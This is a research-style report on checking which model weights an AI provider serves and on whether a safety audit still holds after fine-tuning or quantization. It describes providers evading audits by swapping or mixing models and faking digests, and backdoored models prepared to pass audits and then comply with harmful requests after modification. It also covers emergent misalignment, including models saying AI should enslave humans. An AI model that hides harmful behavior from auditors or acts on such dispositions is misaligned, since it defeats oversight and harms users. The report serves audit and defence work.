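In *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute*, Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026) reverse-engineered Apple's software so that they could send the model their own questions from a Mac and study its answers. They found the same model throughout their experiments, from December 2025 to early March 2026, despite the announcement of a new model in January.

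They also found that a service can behave differently from its published source code. Apple's code includes a signature check on one type of access token, but the servers accepted tokens whose signatures the researchers had overwritten with zeros, apparently because Apple had left the check switched off. Outsiders also can't rebuild Apple's published binaries from source.

In June 2026, Apple extended the system to Google's data centers. In *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, Apple promises to publish all binaries and a verifiable ledger of the hardware, but again doesn't mention logging the weights. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper* describes hardware that proves it is running the expected code. According to *OpenPcc*, neither Anthropic nor Google has published the binaries or source code for its confidential system.

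Tinfoil does cover the weights, putting their root hash in a public configuration file and recording each release's measurements in a public append-only log. According to Tinfoil's *simple attestation architecture*, software on the customer's device verifies the attestation before sending any data. Apple could also log a root hash without publishing its weights.

### TOPLOC: checking an answer with a second pass

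A provider without trusted hardware can use the model's hidden states as evidence of which weights it ran. A hidden state is the long list of numbers that a language model's last layer produces for each token, from which the model predicts the next token. Different weights produce different hidden states. Saving all of them for 100,000 requests of 4,096 tokens each to a 70-billion-weight Llama model would take about 6.7 TB of storage.

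Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues (2025), in *TOPLOC*, store a much smaller commitment:

1. For every 32 tokens of the answer, the provider finds the 128 largest numbers in the hidden states. Rounding differences between GPUs affect large numbers less than small ones.
2. It fits a polynomial through their positions and values, and sends the coefficients. This takes 258 bytes.
3. A verifier with its own copy of the weights runs the prompt and the finished answer through the model.
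4. It finds the 128 largest numbers in its own hidden states and compares them with the polynomial's values at those positions.
5. It accepts the answer if the differences are below fixed limits.

With two numbers instead of 128, the polynomial is a straight line:

```
Provider's largest numbers:  9 at position 1 and 3 at position 4
Line through both:           P(x) = 11 − 2x
Provider sends:              11 and −2

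Verifier with the same model
  finds:    9 at position 1 and 3 at position 4
  P gives:  9 and 3, which match

Verifier with a different model
  finds:    8 at position 2 and 6 at position 5
  P gives:  7 and 1, which don't match
```

Checking an answer is much faster than writing it. To write a single 1,000-token answer, a GPU goes through all the weights about 1,000 times, once for each token. The verifier already has the text, so it can process all the tokens in one pass. Jaghouar and colleagues put the speedup at up to 100 times.

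The hospital doesn't have V3, so it would need an auditor to do this. The auditor could first hash its copy of V3 and check the hash against R₃, which would tie the answer to the record chain.

Ong and colleagues tested TOPLOC mainly on three models with 8 to 10 billion weights. The most important measure was how many of the 128 numbers differed in their exponent, the part that gives a number's rough size. TOPLOC rejects an answer if more than 38 differ:

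| What the provider changed | Exponents that differed |
|---|---|
| Type or number of GPUs | At most 20 |
| Software for the attention layers | At most 28 |
| Added an instruction to praise tacos | At least 67 |
| Added an instruction to avoid discussing poverty | At least 74 |
| Added an instruction to advertise a vitamin supplement | At least 95 |
| Used a different model | At least 125 |

TOPLOC classified every case correctly. However, Ong and colleagues chose the limits after analyzing errors from these same experiments, so the perfect score is partly a result of that choice. The wide gap between 28 and 67 is better evidence that the method works.

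It also detected a provider that used 16-bit numbers after promising 32-bit ones. The difference between 8-bit and 16-bit numbers was much smaller, and detecting it reliably might require the provider and verifier to use the same hardware and software.

Ong and colleagues warn that slight fine-tuning updates are difficult to detect. This is a serious gap for a record chain because, if V2 is a small patch to V1, a provider that kept running the faulty V1 might pass a check against V2.

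A provider can also have a cheaper model write the answer, then run the finished text through the promised model once to produce the commitments. The hidden states will be correct even though the promised model generated none of the text.

### How INTELLECT-2 used it

The volunteers who generated answers for the INTELLECT-2 training run had a motive to cheat, because a smaller or quantized model would have produced answers faster. The trainer therefore required TOPLOC commitments with every answer. Computing them slowed the volunteers' machines by only about 1%.

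Trusted validators checked a random sample of the submitted answers, usually within a minute. Volunteers didn't know in advance which answers the validators would check. If a file failed, the validators rejected it, and the system penalized the volunteer's machine and removed it from the pool.

Jaghouar and colleagues added a check for text generated by a smaller model than the one promised. The validator examines the probability that the promised model assigns to each token. If a smaller model generated the text, some tokens get a probability near 0, so the probabilities cluster around both 0 and 1.

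Volunteers could also save work by cutting answers short. The validator therefore required each answer to reach the maximum length or end with a stop token that the promised model gave a probability above 10%. A fixed formula chose the questions, so volunteers couldn't pick easy ones.

A volunteer who used the previous checkpoint instead of the current one might still have passed, since neighboring checkpoints in such a run are nearly identical. Any such substitution probably did little harm to the training, because in preliminary tests on a smaller model, training on answers from checkpoints up to four steps old worked as well as training on current ones. But an auditor checking whether a provider has installed a safety patch can't accept answers from the checkpoint before the patch.

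### Testing an API from outside

Without the provider's cooperation, customers can only send questions and study the answers. *KBF* (2026), one of the best recent results, tests resellers of other companies' models this way. It asks questions near the limit of what the model knows and compares the reseller's answers with those from the developer's official API.

It detected all 155 substitutions that would have made economic sense across 16 commercial services from eight model families, and it raised no false alarms in 16 comparisons of a model with itself. With only 16 comparisons, though, there would be about a 5% chance of seeing no false alarms even if the true rate were 17%. By the same calculation, the true miss rate for substitutions could be about 2%, or higher if the 155 substitutions reuse the same 16 services and so aren't independent.

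The test's reference is also a problem for a record chain. If the developer replaced V3 with X on its own servers, an honest reseller would pass on X's answers, and they would match the developer's.

*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by comparing the API with an authentic copy of the model on the auditor's own machine. Suppose the auditor generates 99 answers to a question with its copy of V3, gets one from the API and ranks all 100 by a numerical score. If the API runs V3 with the same settings, its answer is equally likely to land in any of the 100 places. If the API's answers to many questions cluster at one end of the ranking, the model or its settings are different.

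The researchers tested this method on quantized models, harmful fine-tuning, jailbreak prompts (which get a model to ignore its safety training) and complete replacement of the model. It detected more of these changes than earlier methods with the same limited number of questions. The questions also look ordinary, so a provider can't easily recognize the test and switch to the right model.

*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) lists that kind of switching as one way to evade an audit. Others are quantizing the model, limiting the information in each response, and randomly mixing answers from the right and wrong models.

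Mixing can greatly increase the number of questions a test needs. Suppose a test compares average scores and needs 200 questions to detect a complete replacement. If the provider replaces only one answer in ten, the difference between the averages shrinks to a tenth, so the test needs roughly 100 times as many questions, or 20,000. Replacing one answer in a hundred would save the provider less money, but the test would need about two million questions to detect it.

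### What a signature on each answer shows

In Sharif's draft standard, the server signs every answer. The signature covers digests of the question and answer, the time, a random number, the model's name and the digest of its weights. Sharif intends this to prevent model impersonation, among other things.

Suppose the provider runs X but copies H(V3) into the digest field. The signature still verifies and the digest still matches R₃. The signature shows only that someone with the key approved this answer to this question, not which weights produced the text.

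The draft also has a deployment record, which links the signing key to the weights and has a field for a hardware attestation. But the procedure for checking the full chain only verifies signatures and compares digests. It doesn't check the attestation, so a provider could make false statements in both records and still pass.

A signature is stronger evidence if the attested server created the key, never releases it, and signs only answers it computed from the checked weights. The hospital then has to verify the attestation as well as the signature. Someone who extracts the key from the hardware can still produce equally valid signatures on X's answers.

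### Behavior set outside the weights

Even a server that runs exactly V3 can behave differently from the model the auditor tested. The provider also controls:

- the system prompt, which may tell the model to promote a product or avoid a subject
- any adapters that the server loads alongside the weights
- routing, such as sending easy questions to a smaller model
- safety filters that block or replace some questions and answers
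- sampling settings, which determine how often the model picks a less likely word
- the serving software, including its faults and the amount of text it lets the model read.

In one documented example, OpenAI changed GPT-4o's system prompt during the sycophancy problem in April 2025. A customer who checked only the weights that night would have seen no difference.

To cover such changes, a provider would need to publish a deployment record with at least these fields:

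```
checkpoint   H(R₃)
files        root hash of the weights, adapters, tokenizer and chat template
software     measurement of the server software and its startup settings
hardware     type of chip and the number format used for calculations
prompt       digest of the system prompt
sampling     default settings and the range customers may choose from
routing      every model that may answer, and the rule for choosing
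filters      digests of the safety filters and their settings
period       when this configuration started and ended
previous     digest of the last deployment record
signature    by the provider
```

OpenAI's change would then have produced a new record with the same checkpoint but a different prompt digest. While OpenAI was returning to the older weights, two deployment records would have applied at once, so each answer would have needed to include the digest of its own record.

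The provider could put false values in these fields, so the attested software should fill in as many as possible itself. This is difficult for routing and filters, which may run on other machines. Apple partly avoids the problem by having the phone specify the model and its settings inside the encrypted request, where the load balancers can't change them.

TOPLOC could help verify the prompt field if the auditor knows the declared system prompt, since even the short instruction about tacos changed the hidden states enough to fail the check. *KBF* is less suitable because it is designed to tolerate differences in how services run the same model. This protects honest resellers from false accusations, but a reseller that adds a system prompt may also pass.

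Once the provider finds a fault in one version of its software, the hospital can use the deployment record to look up which of its past answers came from that version and decide which ones to check again. The record can't reveal a fault that nobody has discovered.

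## Whether an audit of the ancestor still holds for the descendant

Suppose descent is proved beyond doubt. The contractor fine-tuned V0 exactly as declared, the developer's patch is genuine, a second firm has quantized V2 and reproduced V3 bit for bit, and the hospital's questions really go to V3. The auditor found that V0 refused 99% of dangerous requests, but nobody has measured V3's refusal rate, and V3 is three changes away from V0.

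### Small fine-tunes that weaken refusals

In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight chat models with 8 to 32 billion weights on harmless data, then tested each resulting model on 288 harmful requests. Most runs trained an adapter on only 1,600 examples. Of the 138 models, 84 had a rate of compliance with the harmful requests at least 10 percentage points higher than their ancestor's.

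Llama-3.1-8B originally complied with 0.7% of the requests. After fine-tuning on general instructions or coding tasks, its adapter versions complied with 34 to 59%, and versions in which every weight could change complied with 54 to 84%.

The type of data mattered. All 21 adapters trained on Alpaca, a set of general instructions, weakened refusals in the seven main models, raising compliance by a median of 22 points. Math problems and medical exam questions mostly had little effect, but the math problems raised compliance by 23 to 35 points in one model, OLMo-2-13B. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) also reports that Llama 2 and Mistral became less safe after training on the same math problems. An auditor therefore can't approve a fine-tune just because its subject is harmless. A small dataset doesn't guarantee safety either, since *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) cites earlier findings that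 the damage sometimes levels off after as few as 100 examples.

Chance also affects the results. Cao and colleagues ran each combination of model and dataset with three random seeds, and the results differed by a median of 5 points and by as much as 26. Two honest contractors could therefore follow the same instructions and produce models that differ noticeably in safety.

In the running example, the contractor trained V1 on refusals, which should make this problem less likely. The developer's patch is more concerning if it trained V2 only on correct answers to ordinary questions.

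### Narrow training that changes behavior broadly

Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which every answer contained a security hole, then asked it questions unrelated to code. In about 20% of its answers, it gave violent advice, said that AI should enslave humans, or was misaligned in some other way. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers, while the newer GPT-4.1 gave them about 50% of the time after fine-tuning.

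Training on secure code did not have this effect. Neither did training on the same insecure code when the user in each example had asked for it, for instance for teaching. A small difference in the text around the code changed the outcome, and nobody could see that difference from a dataset's digest.

The fine-tuned models typically still refused explicitly harmful requests, so an auditor who repeated the original refusal tests might have found nothing wrong. When Betley and colleagues asked for answers formatted as Python code, misaligned answers became more frequent and appeared even in models that had seemed unaffected.

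The effect also occurs in a model the size of V0. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that training a 70-billion-parameter Llama on risky financial advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7%.

A single safety score doesn't describe such a change well. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight models on 13 datasets known to cause the effect and tested them for eight kinds of bad behavior, including deception, discrimination and sycophancy. Models with nearly the same overall rate of bad behavior could differ greatly in which behaviors had worsened. For 12 of the datasets, the researchers also trained control models on the same prompts with good answers, and these showed almost no effect.

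Researchers chose most of these datasets because they contained bad answers, so the results don't mean that every narrow update is dangerous. But a contractor could easily collect insecure code without noticing.

### Honest quantization

Quantization usually has little effect on a model's measured ability. *Silent Failures in Quantized LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that accuracy fell by at most 3.1 points across five models and four benchmarks. It notes that no standard evaluation would flag a drop this small, but warns against concluding that quantization is safe.

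A model's refusals can change even when its accuracy hardly does. *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (2026) found changes in two small models, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B. The quantized Llama complied with fewer jailbreak prompts in one test, but it also refused more harmless requests written in a similar style. Random errors of the same size as the rounding errors shifted the models' results by up to several points in either direction, but these shifts averaged almost zero. The shifts from real quantization therefore seem to be more than noise.

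The changes also depended on the quantization tool. Another method, AWQ, reproduced the shift in Qwen but not the one in Llama. A common 4-bit GGUF format changed neither model's behavior, but a version of Qwen made with a different tool at the same number of bits per weight did behave differently. "Quantized to 4 bits" in R₃ is therefore too vague to predict the effect on refusals, so someone has to test the file itself.

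### Models that pass the audit and change later

The most difficult cases for a record chain are those in which someone prepares the ancestor, V0, to behave well in the audit but badly after an innocent user makes a routine modification.

*All-in-One* (Zhan, Egashira and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated this with four models of up to 8 billion weights. It tested three hidden behaviors: complying with dangerous requests, inserting a brand name into answers, and responding to a secret phrase. Before modification, the prepared models showed the behavior at most 6% of the time. After quantization, pruning (removing some of the weights) or merging with other models, the behavior appeared at least 20% of the time in 137 of 156 cases.

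The results for a version of Llama-3.1-8B prepared to comply with dangerous requests include:

| What the user did | Requests it complied with |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 6% |
| Quantized it to 4 bits with GGUF | 11% |
| Quantized it to 4 bits with GPTQ | 45% |
| Quantized it to 4 bits with NF4 | 76% |
| Merged it with a harmless model | 98% |

This model kept about 91% of the original's performance on general benchmarks. An auditor with both versions might have noticed the loss, but the auditor of a new model has no original to compare it with.

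Fine-tuning can have the same effect. Gloaguen, Vero and colleagues (2025), in *Watch your steps*, fine-tuned a prepared Llama-3.2-3B and the ordinary version on the same public datasets, then measured how often each complied with harmful requests:

| Training data | Ordinary model | Prepared model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.4% | 3.1% |
| General instructions | 11.0% | 55.5% |
| Medical questions | 22.5% | 92.1% |
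| Math | 24.2% | 94.7% |
| Code | 42.7% | 89.9% |

Before fine-tuning, the prepared model looked slightly safer than the ordinary one. Fine-tuning made the ordinary model less safe too, so a bad result afterward doesn't by itself show that anyone tampered with the ancestor.

Both are laboratory demonstrations on small models. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that nobody had tested the fine-tuning version on models above 3 billion weights and that preparing one takes a lot of computation. Zhan and colleagues have since reported a preliminary experiment, apparently on an 8-billion-weight model, in which harmless fine-tuning also triggered hidden behavior that other modifications were meant to trigger.

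If the developer had prepared V0 in one of these ways, every record in the chain would still be true. The auditor did test V0 and find it safe, the contractor did train on the declared examples, and the quantizer did convert V2. Re-execution, zero-knowledge proofs and trusted hardware would therefore confirm each step.

Limits on quantization error wouldn't help either. Sharif's draft recommends rejecting a quantized model if its errors exceed a maximum set for the quantization method. This could catch someone who altered the weights during the conversion, but V3's errors would be normal. The draft doesn't cover tests of behavior.

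Exact reproduction shows only that V3 is the correct rounding of V2. Many full-precision models round to the same quantized file, and *Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models* (2026) points out that certifying one of these models does not guarantee that the others behave the same way.

### What lineage is still good for

A proven line of descent makes it easier to decide what to retest. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that a model's internal activations on the test questions, recorded before a narrow fine-tune, could predict detailed alignment scores afterward. An auditor who kept V0's activations could start with the questions on which V1 is most likely to score poorly.

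Cao and colleagues' results suggest another quick check. They trained a simple classifier on the ancestor's activations to distinguish harmful from harmless requests, then applied it unchanged to the descendants. On activations from the end of the request, it worked as well as before in all 138 models. On activations from just before the answer began, the separation between harmful and harmless requests was a median of 38% of its original size in models with weakened refusals, compared with 87% in the others. The separation tended to be smaller in models whose harmful compliance had risen more.

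The auditor could therefore save a classifier from V0 and use it as an early warning on V1. The classifier would have to read the activations just before the answer, since those at the earlier position showed no problem even in the worst models. V1 must also actually descend from V0, because an unrelated model would arrange its activations differently. A normal reading wouldn't rule out a prepared ancestor, because Cao and colleagues tested only ordinary ones.

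Lineage is even more useful when an ancestor proves faulty. *Quantization Blindspots* (2025) planted backdoors in image classifiers and then quantized them. The backdoors still worked more than 90% of the time, but none of five detection methods found them in the 8-bit versions, though one had found them at full precision. If the same holds for language models, an auditor could miss a backdoor in V3 that is detectable in V0. Once somebody finds it in V0, the records show which descendants need to be withdrawn or tested.

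The chain also helps establish who is responsible for bad behavior. If the developer has kept the old weights, an auditor can test V0, V1, V2 and V3 in turn and see where the behavior first appears. But if V0 was prepared to misbehave only after quantization, V2 will pass and V3 will fail, and the party that quantized V2 will wrongly appear responsible. To check for this, the auditor should also quantize V0 and, for comparison, an ordinary model with the same tool. If only V0 then misbehaves, the fault was probably there from the start.

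### What would let an audit carry over

An earlier result is useful for a later version only if somebody can repeat the test and compare the scores. Tan and colleagues propose attaching a hashed summary of basic tests to each model's digest, though they acknowledge that integrity checks alone cannot rule out backdoors. For the record chain, the "evaluation" field could hold the digest of a report like this:

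```
model      digest of the exact files tested
settings   system prompt, sampling settings and serving software
tests      digest of the questions and the scoring rules
answers    digest of everything the model answered
scores     one for each behavior, with the number of questions
baseline   V0's scores on the same questions
tester     who ran the tests
```

Each new version should be compared with V0, the model the auditor examined, as well as with the previous version. Suppose the auditor allows harmful compliance to rise by up to 5 points. If V1, V2 and V3 are each 4 points worse than the version before, each passes the comparison with the previous version, but V3 is 12 points worse than V0.

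How much needs retesting depends on the change:

| Change | What to check |
|---|---|
| The same weights in new files | Canonical digest and a scan of the new files |
| Return to weights tested earlier | Digest and current settings |
| Fine-tune or patch that changes the weights | All behavior tests, including subjects unrelated to the training |
| Quantization, pruning or merging | All behavior tests on the resulting file |

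As in Liang and colleagues' scheme, the auditor should hold back some questions until the developer has published H(V3). If the auditor writes these questions and publishes their digest during the audit of V0, the developer can later confirm that they weren't chosen to make V3 fail. Each new version needs a fresh set, because questions are no longer secret once the auditor reveals them.

The auditor could also look for a prepared ancestor by making some descendants during the first audit. It would quantize V0 with the most popular tools, fine-tune it on a few ordinary datasets, and do the same to a comparable model. This would have exposed many of the models described above, but not reliably. In one of Zhan and colleagues' tests, the hidden behavior appeared 16% of the time when the user adjusted the quantization with one standard set of texts, and at least 82% of the time with three others.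 The researchers advise testing models in the form people will use.

The auditor might instead be able to approve certain changes in advance. A limit on the number of examples or the distance between the weights is easy to check, but the fine-tunes that weakened refusals were small by either measure. Restricting the model's activations during training may work better. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), a narrow fine-tune normally produced 27.7% misaligned answers. Blocking a small set of directions in the activations throughout training reduced this to zero. Applying the same restriction to the weight updates left the rate at 26.6%, so a rule based only on the weights could easily miss a harmful change. Trusted hardware could attest that the contractor's program had applied the restriction to the activations.

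*Unforgotten Safety* instead adapts methods that help a model keep old skills while it learns new ones. Using either approach could be a good condition for approving a fine-tune, but the auditor would still need to test the fine-tuned model.

Tests also miss rare behavior. If V3 misbehaves on one request in a thousand, a test with 288 requests has about a 75% chance of finding nothing. A model with a backdoor triggered by a secret phrase could answer any number of ordinary questions normally. When a retest does find a problem, the auditor can stop renewing its daily approval.

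### What the law counts as a new or changed model

The European Union's AI Act places duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose model. According to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025), another company that modifies the model may also become a provider if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission generally presumes such a change when the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute, and it expects few current modifications to reach that level.

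Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27* explains that if the modifier doesn't know and can't estimate the original model's training compute, the threshold becomes a third of 10²⁵ operations for models with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for others.

The threshold is far above the amount of training that can change a model's behavior. If the developer trained V0 on 15 trillion tokens, the threshold, a third of the training compute, is about 2.1 × 10²⁴ operations. Fine-tuning V0 on 1,600 examples, the number Cao and colleagues used, would take about 1.4 × 10¹⁸ operations even if each example had 2,048 tokens. The threshold is about 1.5 million times that amount.

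The threshold doesn't apply to the original provider. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) explains that later training by the provider, or on its behalf, is part of the same model's lifecycle and never creates a new model. Since the contractor worked for the developer, V1 would legally be the same model as V0. These rules determine who has a provider's duties, so they don't imply that V1 is as safe as V0.

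Three US states have laws for "frontier" models, those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting later fine-tuning. V0 used about a sixteenth of that, so none of the three laws would cover it. According to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), New York's amended RAISE Act copied much of California's SB 53. A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one.

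The developer largely decides what counts as substantial. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* notes that the developer's published safety framework must address when a modification is large enough to require disclosure. A developer could presumably choose a rule under which a small patch needs no new report. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) says that in New York, companies that only use or host other companies' models are not frontier developers. The hospital and the hub would therefore have no such duties.

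The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) uses the same approach to modified models and adds independent audits. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) calls it the first US law to require them. From 2028, developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must hire an outside auditor every year to report on whether they have substantially complied with the Act's safety and transparency rules and to assess their internal controls. The Act does not require the auditor to test any particular checkpoint, so a company could pass an audit and release several new versions before the next audit.

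The Illinois law also does not require cryptographic proof of lineage. The transparency report must include items such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses, and large developers must add machine-readable summaries of their risk assessments. The law does not require the report to include a digest or name a parent model. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the Illinois, California and New York laws as sharing one core template, so the other two probably don't require such proof either. The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes the duties that follow from a significant modification as a matter of documentation.

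Sharif's draft argues that its signed records would help a company comply with several articles of the EU AI Act, including those on record-keeping and cybersecurity, but this doesn't make them a legal requirement.

A developer could still be fined for a false claim about an audit. In Illinois, a large developer that makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, unless it made the statement reasonably and in good faith. A developer would have difficulty relying on that exception if it used V0's audit to vouch for a later frontier model while knowing that its own tests showed a new danger.
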